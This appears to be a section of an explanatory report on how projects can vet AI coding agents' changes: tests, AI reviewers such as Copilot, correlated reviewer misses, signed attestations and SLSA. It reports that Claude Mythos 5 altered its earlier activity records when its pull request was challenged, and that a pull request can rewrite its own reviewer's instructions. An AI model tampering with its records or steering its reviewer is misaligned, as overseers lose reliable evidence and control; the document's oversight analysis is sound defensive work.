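Maintainers who can't learn enough about their agent can still check each change before merging it. Automated tests can check changes without a person, and so can AI reviewers, which read a pull request and comment on it or approve it.

### What a passing test proves

Updating the date package from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 should not change how the calendar library works. The library's tests are well suited to checking this because they record its previous behavior, and developers wrote them long before the update. If they pass, everything they cover still works.

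The parser fix is supposed to change what the library does. All the existing tests passed while the bug was there, so passing them now doesn't show that the bug is gone, only that the fix hasn't broken something else. The evidence that the fix works has to come from the new test, which the agent wrote.

Tests that agents supply can be nearly useless as a substitute for human approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged fixes that agents had written for slow code. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Some of those tests may have usefully checked that the new code still gave the right answers, but they couldn't show that it was faster. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes themselves, 18 met their standard for a real improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

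A rule that new tests must fail on the old code would catch many of these, but not a test based on the same misunderstanding of the request as the fix. If the agent may also edit existing tests, those are no longer independent evidence either, so StrongDM sensibly keeps many of its test scenarios outside the codebase.

### Changes that passed the tests and failed with maintainers

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human judgement. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the pull requests and judged that none could be merged as is, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation.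 The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work was still useful as a draft.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three widely used Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

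The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR measured the agents against that figure instead of 100%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the agent changes that had passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Badly written code mostly affects the maintainers, who have to work with it later, while a fix that breaks something else also affects users. A team that cared only about users could reasonably accept some of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected.

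The agents had one attempt, without the feedback that human contributors usually get. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so "half" is not a good estimate for current agents.

Newer models still fall well short on harder work. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from projects they maintain. The developers wrote "blocker" criteria, which cover faults that a maintainer would treat as hard stops in a review, according to *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution that fails any of these criteria scores zero. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

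The same two models lead a similar benchmark from November. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) gave seven models 100 change requests from 87 projects, with five attempts at each. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, including partial credit for incomplete work. On 80 of the requests, no model earned full credit on all five attempts.

Neither score is a merge rate. Pigott chose tasks that current models found difficult, and the median reference solution changed 471 lines. The same models would probably do much better on a 60-line parser fix. But even there, an agent could easily commit one of the faults that Cognition tests for, which is fixing a bug where the user reported it and leaving the same bug in nearby code. Suppose the calendar library reads to-do items with a separate function that crashes on the same truncated files. A fix that covered only events would pass every old test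 and the agent's new one, but a maintainer who remembered the other function would ask about it.

A failed test is much stronger evidence about a change than a passed one. METR also showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 reported problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of the 27. OpenAI found that tests in the benchmark from which METR took its tasks do sometimes reject good work, for instance because they require a function to have a particular name. Still, a project can fairly safely let a failed test block a merge, while letting a pass authorise one is much riskier.

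### Copilot as the approver

GitHub's restrictions on Copilot as an author rely on someone else approving its code. Since September 2026, Copilot's own review service can give that approval. In each review, Copilot now assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve. This is only advice by default, but if administrators turn approvals on, Copilot's approval satisfies the project's required-approval rule as a colleague's would. If auto-merge is also on, a project that requires one approval could merge a change that no human has read.

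According to GitHub, company or organisation administrators can forbid these approvals, and repository administrators can limit them to chosen file paths. An approval lapses when someone adds new commits. GitHub still labels the feature a public preview.

In August 2026, GitHub extended Copilot's full automatic reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent. It is unclear from GitHub's introduction to the reviewer and its instructions for using it whether an approval counts on those pull requests. The reviewer has its own account name, so the usual ban on approving one's own work may not apply. A project could test this in a spare repository. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* recommends that projects require third-party approval for agents' changes, and one Copilot service approving another's work would be a poor substitute.

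According to GitHub, Copilot does not review files that list dependencies, such as `package.json`. The event-stream attacker began by adding a dependency, which is a change to that kind of file. A project that lets Copilot approve changes therefore needs a separate rule for new dependencies.

Copilot also takes its review instructions from the proposed version of the code, not from the main branch. GitHub says this lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the instructions that its own reviewer follows. A project should assign the instruction files a human code owner and exclude them from the paths Copilot may approve. GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's reviews with a human one.

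### What the studies of AI reviewers measured

The most quotable evidence against AI reviewers is a difference in merge rates. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,109 pull requests opened by coding agents. Among those that had received comments but no formal decision, projects merged 45.20% of the ones reviewed only by automated reviewers (127 of 281) and 68.37% of the ones reviewed only by people (804 of 1,176). The study concludes that AI reviewers should assist people, not replace them.

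That may be good advice, but the gap in merge rates doesn't establish it, because merge rates don't measure whether reviews were right. If an AI reviewer correctly pointed out that a change was broken and the project closed it, the merge rate for AI-only review would fall. People also choose what to review, so a change that nobody wanted is more likely to end up with only a bot's comments, whatever the bot wrote. About 20% of the changes in the AI-only group were still open, twice the share in the human-only group, which looks more like neglect than bad reviewing.

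None of the study's "AI reviewers", which included security scanners, had formally approved a pull request that they alone reviewed. The study is therefore about comments rather than the approvals that GitHub's new setting concerns.

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the automated comments on the 98 AI-only pull requests that projects closed without merging. In 59 of them, at most 30% of the comments concerned what the researchers counted as a significant problem, such as a crash, a security hole or poor performance. For Copilot, the average share was about 20%. This suggests a lot of noise, though the comments weren't necessarily wrong, since a comment about an unclear name can be correct. The researchers didn't examine the merged pull requests in the same way, so they can't show that noise led projects to close the others. They cite an earlier analysis in which developers acted on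 60% of human comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments from various AI reviewers. Either poor comments or a habit of ignoring bots would explain the difference.

AI systems now review AI-written code on a large scale. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, August 2026) found 248,641 pull requests that an AI product wrote and at least one AI product reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Copilot accounted for most of these.

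Three of the four products that the researchers could compare left about 60% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on other products', although one might expect a product to be more lenient with its own work. A few heavily discussed changes produced most of the difference, and the products' own changes may not have been similar to the others they reviewed. The data also don't show which comments were correct, or whether a person had reviewed the code too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a better experiment, in which researchers plant known faults in realistic pull requests and count how many each reviewer finds.

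A project that wants to rely on an AI reviewer needs to know from such an experiment what share of flawed changes the reviewer catches and what share of sound changes it wrongly flags. Merge rates and comment counts don't measure either share. GitHub released an open benchmark in October that could help projects compare reviewers. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes it as using representative pull requests and reference answers from several sources. A project that uses two reviewers also needs to know how often both miss the same flaws.

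### When both reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes, of which 5%, or 500, are flawed. Each of two reviewers misses 10% of flaws, and a change merges only if both accept it. The first reviewer lets 50 flawed changes through. What happens to those 50 depends on how similar the second reviewer is to the first:

share of changes that merge with a flaw = 5% × 10% × c

Here c is the chance that the second reviewer misses a flaw that the first has already missed.

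| Relation between the reviewers | c | Flawed changes merged | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their misses are independent | 10% | 5 | 0.05% |
| They partly overlap | 50% | 25 | 0.25% |
| They miss the same flaws | 100% | 50 | 0.5% |

In the worst case, the second reviewer misses all 50 flaws that the first missed and so adds nothing, although its own miss rate is still 10%. A weaker reviewer could be more useful. If it missed 40% of flaws but its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, only 20 of the 50 would get through.

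Agents often check their work before they open a pull request, so any remaining flaws are ones they failed to notice. A reviewer running the same model may miss far more than 10% of these, even if it does well on code from other authors. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research suggesting that language models favour text that resembles their own, which would make the problem worse. The OpenAI team that has Codex review its own changes and then consult other agents may be getting less protection than one would expect from that many reviews.

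Independent reviewers also raise different false alarms, which gives people more to read. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 sound changes, and a person reads every change that either one flags. Two independent reviewers would flag 1,805 sound changes and 495 flawed ones, so the person would read 2,300. Two identical reviewers would flag 950 and 450, for a total of 1,400. With independent reviewers, the person would therefore read 900 more changes to catch 45 more flaws, or 20 for each additional flaw. That extra reading is well worth it for changes to an application's login check, but probably a waste of time for typo fixes.

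These calculations assume that mistakes are accidental. Someone who wants a harmful change merged will try to find what both reviewers miss, so the average miss rate is a poor measure of that risk.

### What makes a second reviewer different

A project can get a different reviewer by using a different model, but a different product may run the same model under another name. GitHub doesn't let users choose the model behind Copilot's reviews, so a project can't ensure it differs from the model that wrote the code. Even models from rival companies may have learned from much of the same public code and picked up some of the same mistakes.

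Projects can also give reviewers different instructions. One might look only for security problems while another checks whether the change does what the user asked. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend such narrow assignments because they expect fewer false alarms. Separate instructions make both reviewers less likely to neglect the same question, but they won't help with a flaw that the model can't detect.

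Giving a reviewer different information from the agent's probably helps most when the agent has misunderstood what the maintainers want. Suppose the calendar library's maintainers want to drop an unfinished event, but the agent assumed they wanted to keep it with a guessed end time. The agent's code keeps the event, its test checks that the event is kept, and its description gives reasons for keeping it. Three AI reviewers who saw only the pull request could all approve it because it is consistent. One reviewer with a note of what the maintainers wanted could catch the mistake, even if it ran the same model as the agent.

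The reviewer should therefore get the user's original report and the maintainers' decision, and ideally judge the code before it reads the agent's explanation. It could also run the old and new parsers on a collection of real calendar files, which would give it facts the author may not have had.

A human maintainer differs from the agent in all these ways and often knows things that nobody has written down, such as which users depend on an odd behaviour. But a maintainer who reads only an AI summary of the change loses some of that advantage, because the summary may leave out whatever the AI failed to notice.

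### How good is the human review?

The maintainers in METR's 2026 study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged. The sample had only 47 merged human changes, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because standards change and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements must have been about small remaining fixes. Even so, approval seems to depend a good deal on who reviews a change and when.

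Cognition found more direct signs of faults that reviewers had missed. Its developers based their tasks on changes that projects had merged, then checked the merged code closely with help from AI. Their reference solution differed from the merged code in 80% of the tasks. The checks often found unusual cases that the original code handled badly, though not every difference corrected a fault. In one project, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

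These are still poor grounds for dismissing human review. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, a maintainer refused the agent's malicious change, and nobody has counted the faults that ordinary reviewers stop every day. Cognition's developers also spent over 40 hours on each task, and no project could spend that long on a routine pull request.

The main difficulty is the lack of time for review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared agents' and people's changes meant to make software faster. Half of the agents' merged changes were merged less than two minutes (0.03 hours) after being proposed, while the median for people's changes was 2.65 hours. Some developers had no doubt read the agent's code before they opened the pull request, but a second person would have had almost no time to look at it.

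A maintainer with an hour a day for review can spend ten minutes on each of six pull requests, but only two minutes on each of 30. That would leave two seconds a line for the 60-line parser fix. At that speed, the maintainer is mostly relying on the passing checks and the agent's description, as many developers already do with Dependabot's updates.

AI review should be compared with the human review a project actually gets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful maintainer misses 20% of flaws and a hurried one misses 70%. Of the 500 flawed changes, 100 would get past the careful maintainer and 350 past the hurried one. An AI reviewer that missed 40% would let 200 through, which is worse than the careful maintainer but much better than the hurried one. Stripe, where two engineers normally look at each agent's change, probably has more to lose from giving up human review than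 a volunteer project whose only maintainer merges everything within minutes.

AI review also costs less than human review. GitHub says a Copilot review at the default level of effort uses between 25 cents and $5 worth of credits. Fatigue doesn't affect its reviews either. But besides catching flaws, a maintainer has to decide whether the library should have the change at all, and an AI reviewer can check a change against that decision only after a person has made it.

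A project can use its own history to estimate what an AI reviewer would add. The maintainers could take past changes that passed the project's existing review but later needed repair, give the AI reviewer each one as it stood before the merge, and count how many of the faults it finds. They could also give it changes that have held up well, to see how often it flags them without good reason. Recent faults make the best test, because a model may have learned about older ones, and their repairs, from public code.

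## What signed attestations can prove

People who install a project's software usually can't tell whether the project checked its agent's changes carefully. An attestation is a signed statement about how, where or by whom code was written, reviewed or built. It lets outsiders rely on the signer instead of taking the maintainers' word, but this helps only if the signer could know whether the statement was true.

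### From a signature to an attestation

To sign a file, a developer needs two linked numbers, called keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software first reduces the file to a digest, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file has. It then combines the digest with the private key to make a signature, which anyone can check with the public key:

digest = H(file)

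signature = Sign(private key, digest)

Verify(public key, digest, signature) = valid or invalid

The signature is checked against a digest computed from the file, so changing a single character of the file makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the signer was the key's owner, or that the file is safe.

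An attestation adds a claim, and many tools write attestations in a format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps by which people make software. An in-toto statement names a subject, gives its digest and makes a claim about the subject. In an example from GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023), the subject is version 1.2.0 of the sigstore package. The signature covers the whole statement, so moving the claim "tests passed" from one package to another would make the signature invalid.

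A signed attestation can be false even when its signature is valid. A testing service's signed report is good evidence of which tests ran and what the results were, because the service ran them itself. But a package's author could just as easily sign the claim "this code has no security holes", and the signature would be equally valid.

### The parser fix on its way to users

Suppose the calendar library's agent has finished its 60-line parser fix, and the library's maintainers want users to be able to trace the fix from the agent's first commit to the npm package. Four signatures could help.

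| Step | Who signs | What the signature supports | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The developer, the agent's service or GitHub | The holder of this key made this exact commit | GitHub, and anyone with the public key |
| Review and merge | The hosting service, or a tool connected to it | These accounts approved this version under these rules | The project, and users who can get the attestation |
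| Build | The build service | This workflow made this package from this commit | npm, and anyone who downloads the package |
| Publication | npm | The registry accepted this exact file | Anyone who downloads the package |

A commit signature is harder to forge than an author's name, which the attackers who imitated Dependabot could just type in. But the signature may not be the author's. When a project has GitHub combine a pull request's commits into one, GitHub creates the new commit and signs it with its own key. A user who looks only at the main branch can then see that GitHub made the commit, but not who or what wrote the change.

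In most projects, review is the step with the weakest evidence. GitHub shows who approved a pull request on a web page, but that page isn't a signed statement distributed with the code. To turn the approval into an attestation, the hosting service has to sign a record of which accounts approved the final version and which rules were in force.

Build provenance is an attestation that links a package to its source repository and the instructions that built it. For this, npm uses Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore confirms the identity of a person or workflow, issues a certificate that expires within minutes, and records the signature in a public log, so developers don't have to protect a private key for years. On npm, Sigstore confirms that a particular identity built and published a version on a particular build platform, according to Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about Node.js.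 Packages with provenance get a checkmark on npm's website, and developers can check the records with the command `npm audit signatures`.

npm also has to decide whether to accept the package. Automated workflows used to prove their right to publish with a token, a kind of password that might stay valid for months and that attackers could steal. Under trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, a maintainer instead names the repository and the workflow file that may publish. The build service gives each run of the workflow a short-lived token, and npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings. npm then adds provenance automatically, but not for packages built from private repositories, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). A successful check proves that an authorised workflow published the package, and nothing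 about what the workflow put in it.

PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and other registries support trusted publishing too. GitHub says people watch for packages that suddenly stop using it, because a version published without it may have come from an attacker with stolen credentials. Missing provenance can therefore be a warning sign, but only for a package that normally has it.

Since September 2026, projects that can't switch yet have been able to give their automation a token that can add a version to npm's approval queue but can't release it. The token can still change which version npm labels as the latest, so GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) tells maintainers to protect it like any other token. npm plans to stop accepting direct releases in January 2027 from tokens that skip two-factor authentication.

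### Whether an agent can be the second party

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for grading how well a project protects its software from tampering. Its build track covers the step from source code to package. Version 1.2, released in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added a source track for earlier steps, including writing and reviewing the code.

| Source level | What the project must do |
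|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system, such as Git |
| 2 | Preserve the full history, with signed records of who changed what and when |
| 3 | Enforce its own rules on protected branches continuously, and provide evidence of this |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on those branches |

The levels apply only from the moment a project adopts them. If the maintainers of a Level 3 project switch off a rule for an afternoon, Level 3 applies again only from the next change made under that rule. Users could then see that enforcement had lapsed, which addresses the risk of an administrator bypassing the project's rules and merging alone.

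At Level 4, two trusted people must approve the final version of a change, so an edit made during the review needs their approval too. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers of a change that somebody else uploaded. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization" to propose and approve changes, so a bot or an agent can't be either of the two. Copilot's approval can satisfy GitHub's required-approval rule but not SLSA's two-party requirement.

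The requirement is also stricter than GitHub's rule for Copilot's own pull requests. Suppose a maintainer asks Copilot for the parser fix, Copilot opens the pull request, and a colleague approves it. That meets GitHub's rule if the project requires one approval. Under a literal reading of SLSA, though, Copilot uploaded the change and only one trusted person has reviewed it. The maintainer would have to review it too, or take responsibility for uploading it, as Stripe's engineers do when they open pull requests for their agents.

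But Level 4 lets a project permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, and SLSA gives Dependabot as an example. This is more lenient than an early draft of SLSA, which required two people to review "even changes authored by robots", according to a copy of its *Threats and mitigations* page.

SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the project has authorised to act "in explicitly defined contexts", and whose identity and codebase no one can influence unilaterally. A coding agent that only runs a fixed formatter might meet this definition. The agent that wrote the parser fix probably wouldn't, because its task was open-ended and it worked from a stranger's bug report. SLSA mentions a robot's codebase but not its model or instructions, so a project could argue that an agent qualifies even if one developer can rewrite its instructions alone, which would follow the definition's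 wording but defeat its purpose. A permanent exception is also a poor fit for an agent whose model may change every few months.

Because of this exception, a project that lets a robot merge alone can apparently still claim Level 4, so a user who sees "Level 4" can't assume that two people approved a particular change. SLSA lets projects add their own claims to the signed summary, under names that start with `ORG_SOURCE_`. The calendar library could use one to state that a person had reviewed every agent change, but it would have to publish a definition, because SLSA leaves the meaning of such claims to the project.

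Small projects may find these separate claims more useful than the levels. At a working session in April 2025, SLSA contributors discussed letting a project attest to two-party review before it met all the other requirements for Level 3 (SLSA, 2025). A library whose two maintainers review each other's work could then get credit for it. A library with one maintainer can't reach Level 4 without a second trusted person, and an agent doesn't count as one.

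### Labels, session records and agent identities

None of these signatures necessarily shows that an AI wrote the fix. The simplest way to record that is a label in the commit message. In its guidance on AI assistants, the Linux kernel project asks for an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and model version. It forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because that line certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, and only a person can certify that. Despite its name, the line is ordinary text, not a cryptographic signature.

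Labels take little effort to add and work well among people who want to be honest. But a contributor who wants to hide an agent's involvement can leave the label out or delete it, and one who wants to borrow the reputation of a better model can write that model's name instead. PRQL's blank-lines change credited Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. There is no reason to doubt that credit, but a dishonest contributor could edit the same line in seconds.

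A session record contains more detail, such as the developer's request, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. Agent Trace, a format that the maker of the Cursor coding agent proposed in 2026, links lines of code to the conversation that produced them. For the parser fix, a reviewer could check whether the agent first tried to loosen an old test. The project should store the record where the agent can't edit it, because in the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity when someone challenged its pull request.

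Session records can also contain passwords, private code or a customer's data, so many projects couldn't publish them. A project could instead publish a signed digest and keep the record private. If a dispute arose, the project could show the record to an investigator, who could use the digest to confirm that nobody had changed the record since the digest was published.

Proposals for agent identity deal with who was acting and on whose behalf. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues suggest extending the systems people use to log in to websites. One credential would identify the user, another the agent, and a third would record what the user had authorised the agent to do. A project could then distinguish a maintainer's actions from their agent's, which is impossible when both use the same account.

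All of this is more reliable if the service that ran the agent signs it. If the agent ran on its provider's computers, the provider could sign a statement recording which model version produced the change, the change's digest, and which customer started the session. A contributor couldn't forge that statement without the provider's key. Outsiders would still have to trust the provider about which model it used, but the provider at least knows, and it has a reputation to lose.

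The statement would cover only the exact change the agent produced. If a developer corrected two lines, the digest would no longer match, and the project would need a further record of the correction. Agents that run on a developer's own computer are harder to cover, because the provider may see the conversation but not which files the developer finally submitted.

Even a perfect attestation system could prove only that an agent was involved. A developer can copy an agent's code into a new file and commit it under their own name, without any statement from the agent's provider. Projects therefore can't treat a missing statement as proof that a person wrote the code. They could require a signed statement before granting an agent any special permission, which would give honest operators a reason to supply it.

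### Valid signatures on malicious code

Today's attestations would have done little against the event-stream attack. Dominic Tarr had given right9ctrl permission to change the repository and publish releases, so right9ctrl could have run an official build workflow like any other maintainer. Provenance for version 3.3.6 would have correctly passed verification, because the package came from the event-stream repository and an authorised person published it.

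If event-stream's users had also required build provenance for its new dependency, the attacker would have had to put the malicious code in the dependency's public source, where somebody might have read it. But the attacker controlled that source too, so the provenance would still have been valid.

Attestations could have blocked part of the xz attack. If Linux distributions had accepted only releases that a build service made from the repository, a valid release could not have included the component that Jia Tan added only to the release files. The rest of the harmful material was in test files that Jia Tan had committed as an authorised maintainer, so any signature on that commit would have been valid.

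Distributions could also have learned from a source attestation that xz didn't require a second person's approval. That would have been relevant, but it's true of a great many small projects, so it wouldn't have made xz stand out. A distribution that rejected all such projects would have very few packages left.

A real attack has since used packages with valid provenance. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with credential-stealing malware. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages had valid SLSA provenance and that npm's trusted publishing accepted them. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attacker published from temporary branches instead.

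The attestations were accurate there too. The packages had come from Red Hat's repository, and the mistake was to treat that as sufficient. npm's trusted publisher settings include the repository, the workflow file and a GitHub environment, which a project can restrict to particular branches. A project that reviews changes only on the main branch should allow publishing only from that branch, especially if an agent can create branches.

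Adventures in Nodeland describes the takeover of the Axios package as a similar case. It argues that provenance "would have attested to exactly the right person", because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's authenticated session. This holds if the attacker publishes through the usual workflow. If the attacker bypasses it, the new version lacks the usual provenance, and a user's tools could refuse to install it.

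### Two checks that failed in 2026

Attestations also depend on software that compares the right identifiers. In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). When a maintainer authorised a repository, npm recorded its name but not the permanent number that GitHub assigns to it. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could take over the name and publish the package without stealing any credentials.

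GitHub's tokens already contained the permanent number, but npm did not check it until a package's first successful release from the authorised repository. The flaw therefore affected only packages whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. That averages several hundred each, so most were probably obscure. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom tested the attack on its own package, and that Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used it for real. A hijacked release would still have had valid provenance showing the repository name that users expected, so checking the provenance could have reassured a careful user.

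Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new authorisation now expires unless the project publishes successfully within 48 hours, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. According to Zorz, GitHub's statement didn't make clear whether it had also tied authorisations already in use to a permanent identity.

Coding agents increase the risk because they install so many packages. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom's claim that it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. Bloom sells this kind of protection, so its estimates deserve some caution, but GitHub confirmed the flaw.

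Coding agents had a similar fault in how they installed plugins, the add-ons that give them extra abilities. Plugin marketplaces try to keep them safe by pinning each one to a digest of the exact version somebody reviewed. In September 2026, researchers at Air Security reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not confirm that the code they installed was the pinned version. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

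The fix took one extra line, which compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by 21 September, but Microsoft had not. Google said it would not fix the Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool.

The cryptography worked in both cases. GitHub's token held the right number and the marketplace held the right digest, but the software didn't compare them with what it had received. A project that relies on attestations should therefore test that its check rejects a package with the wrong digest, one from the wrong repository and one with no attestation. If the check accepts any of them, a valid attestation on the next package proves little.

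The plugin flaw also means that an attestation might state an agent's model version and instructions correctly even though a substituted plugin changed how the agent behaved. A description of the agent should include digests of the plugins it loaded, not the ones it requested.

### An attestation for the parser fix

An attestation for an agent's change would be most useful if each claim came from whoever could observe the fact. For the calendar library's fix, the claims might look like this:

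| Claim | Who could sign it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model version, instructions and plugins | The service that ran the agent | Whether this configuration handles parsers well |
| The operator who started the work | The service, from the operator's login | Whether someone had stolen the login |
| The task, as a digest of the bug report and the maintainers' decision | The service or GitHub | Whether the agent understood the task |
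| The tests, their version and their results | The testing service | Whether the tests cover the mistake |
| The reviewer, and the version reviewed | GitHub or the review service | How carefully the reviewer read it |

No widely used format combines all of these, but SLSA would permit one. It lets each hosting service choose the format of its detailed records, and it lists code reviews, test results and contributor authentication as things those records could cover.

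The claim about the reviewer needs the most detail. "Reviewed and approved" could refer to a maintainer, a different company's model or a second copy of the model that wrote the fix. The attestation should name the reviewer, give the model version if it was an AI, and list what the reviewer had access to. A user could then see whether that included the maintainers' decision about broken-off files or only the agent's explanation. If the reviewer was human, the attestation should also state whether that person had started the agent.

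Signed attestations would make an agent's track record much harder to fake or misread, because nobody could credit an account's current model or owner with work done under an earlier one. Someone would still have to update the record later to show which changes had needed repair, since nobody can attest to that at the time of the merge.

Every claim in the table could be true of a bad fix. Suppose the maintainers wanted to drop unfinished events, but the agent keeps them with guessed end times. The provider can correctly attest to the model version, the testing service to all the tests passing, and GitHub to a reviewer's approval of the final version. Users would still get calendars with invented end times. Even if the reviewer signed the words "this change is sound", the signature would prove only that the reviewer had said so.
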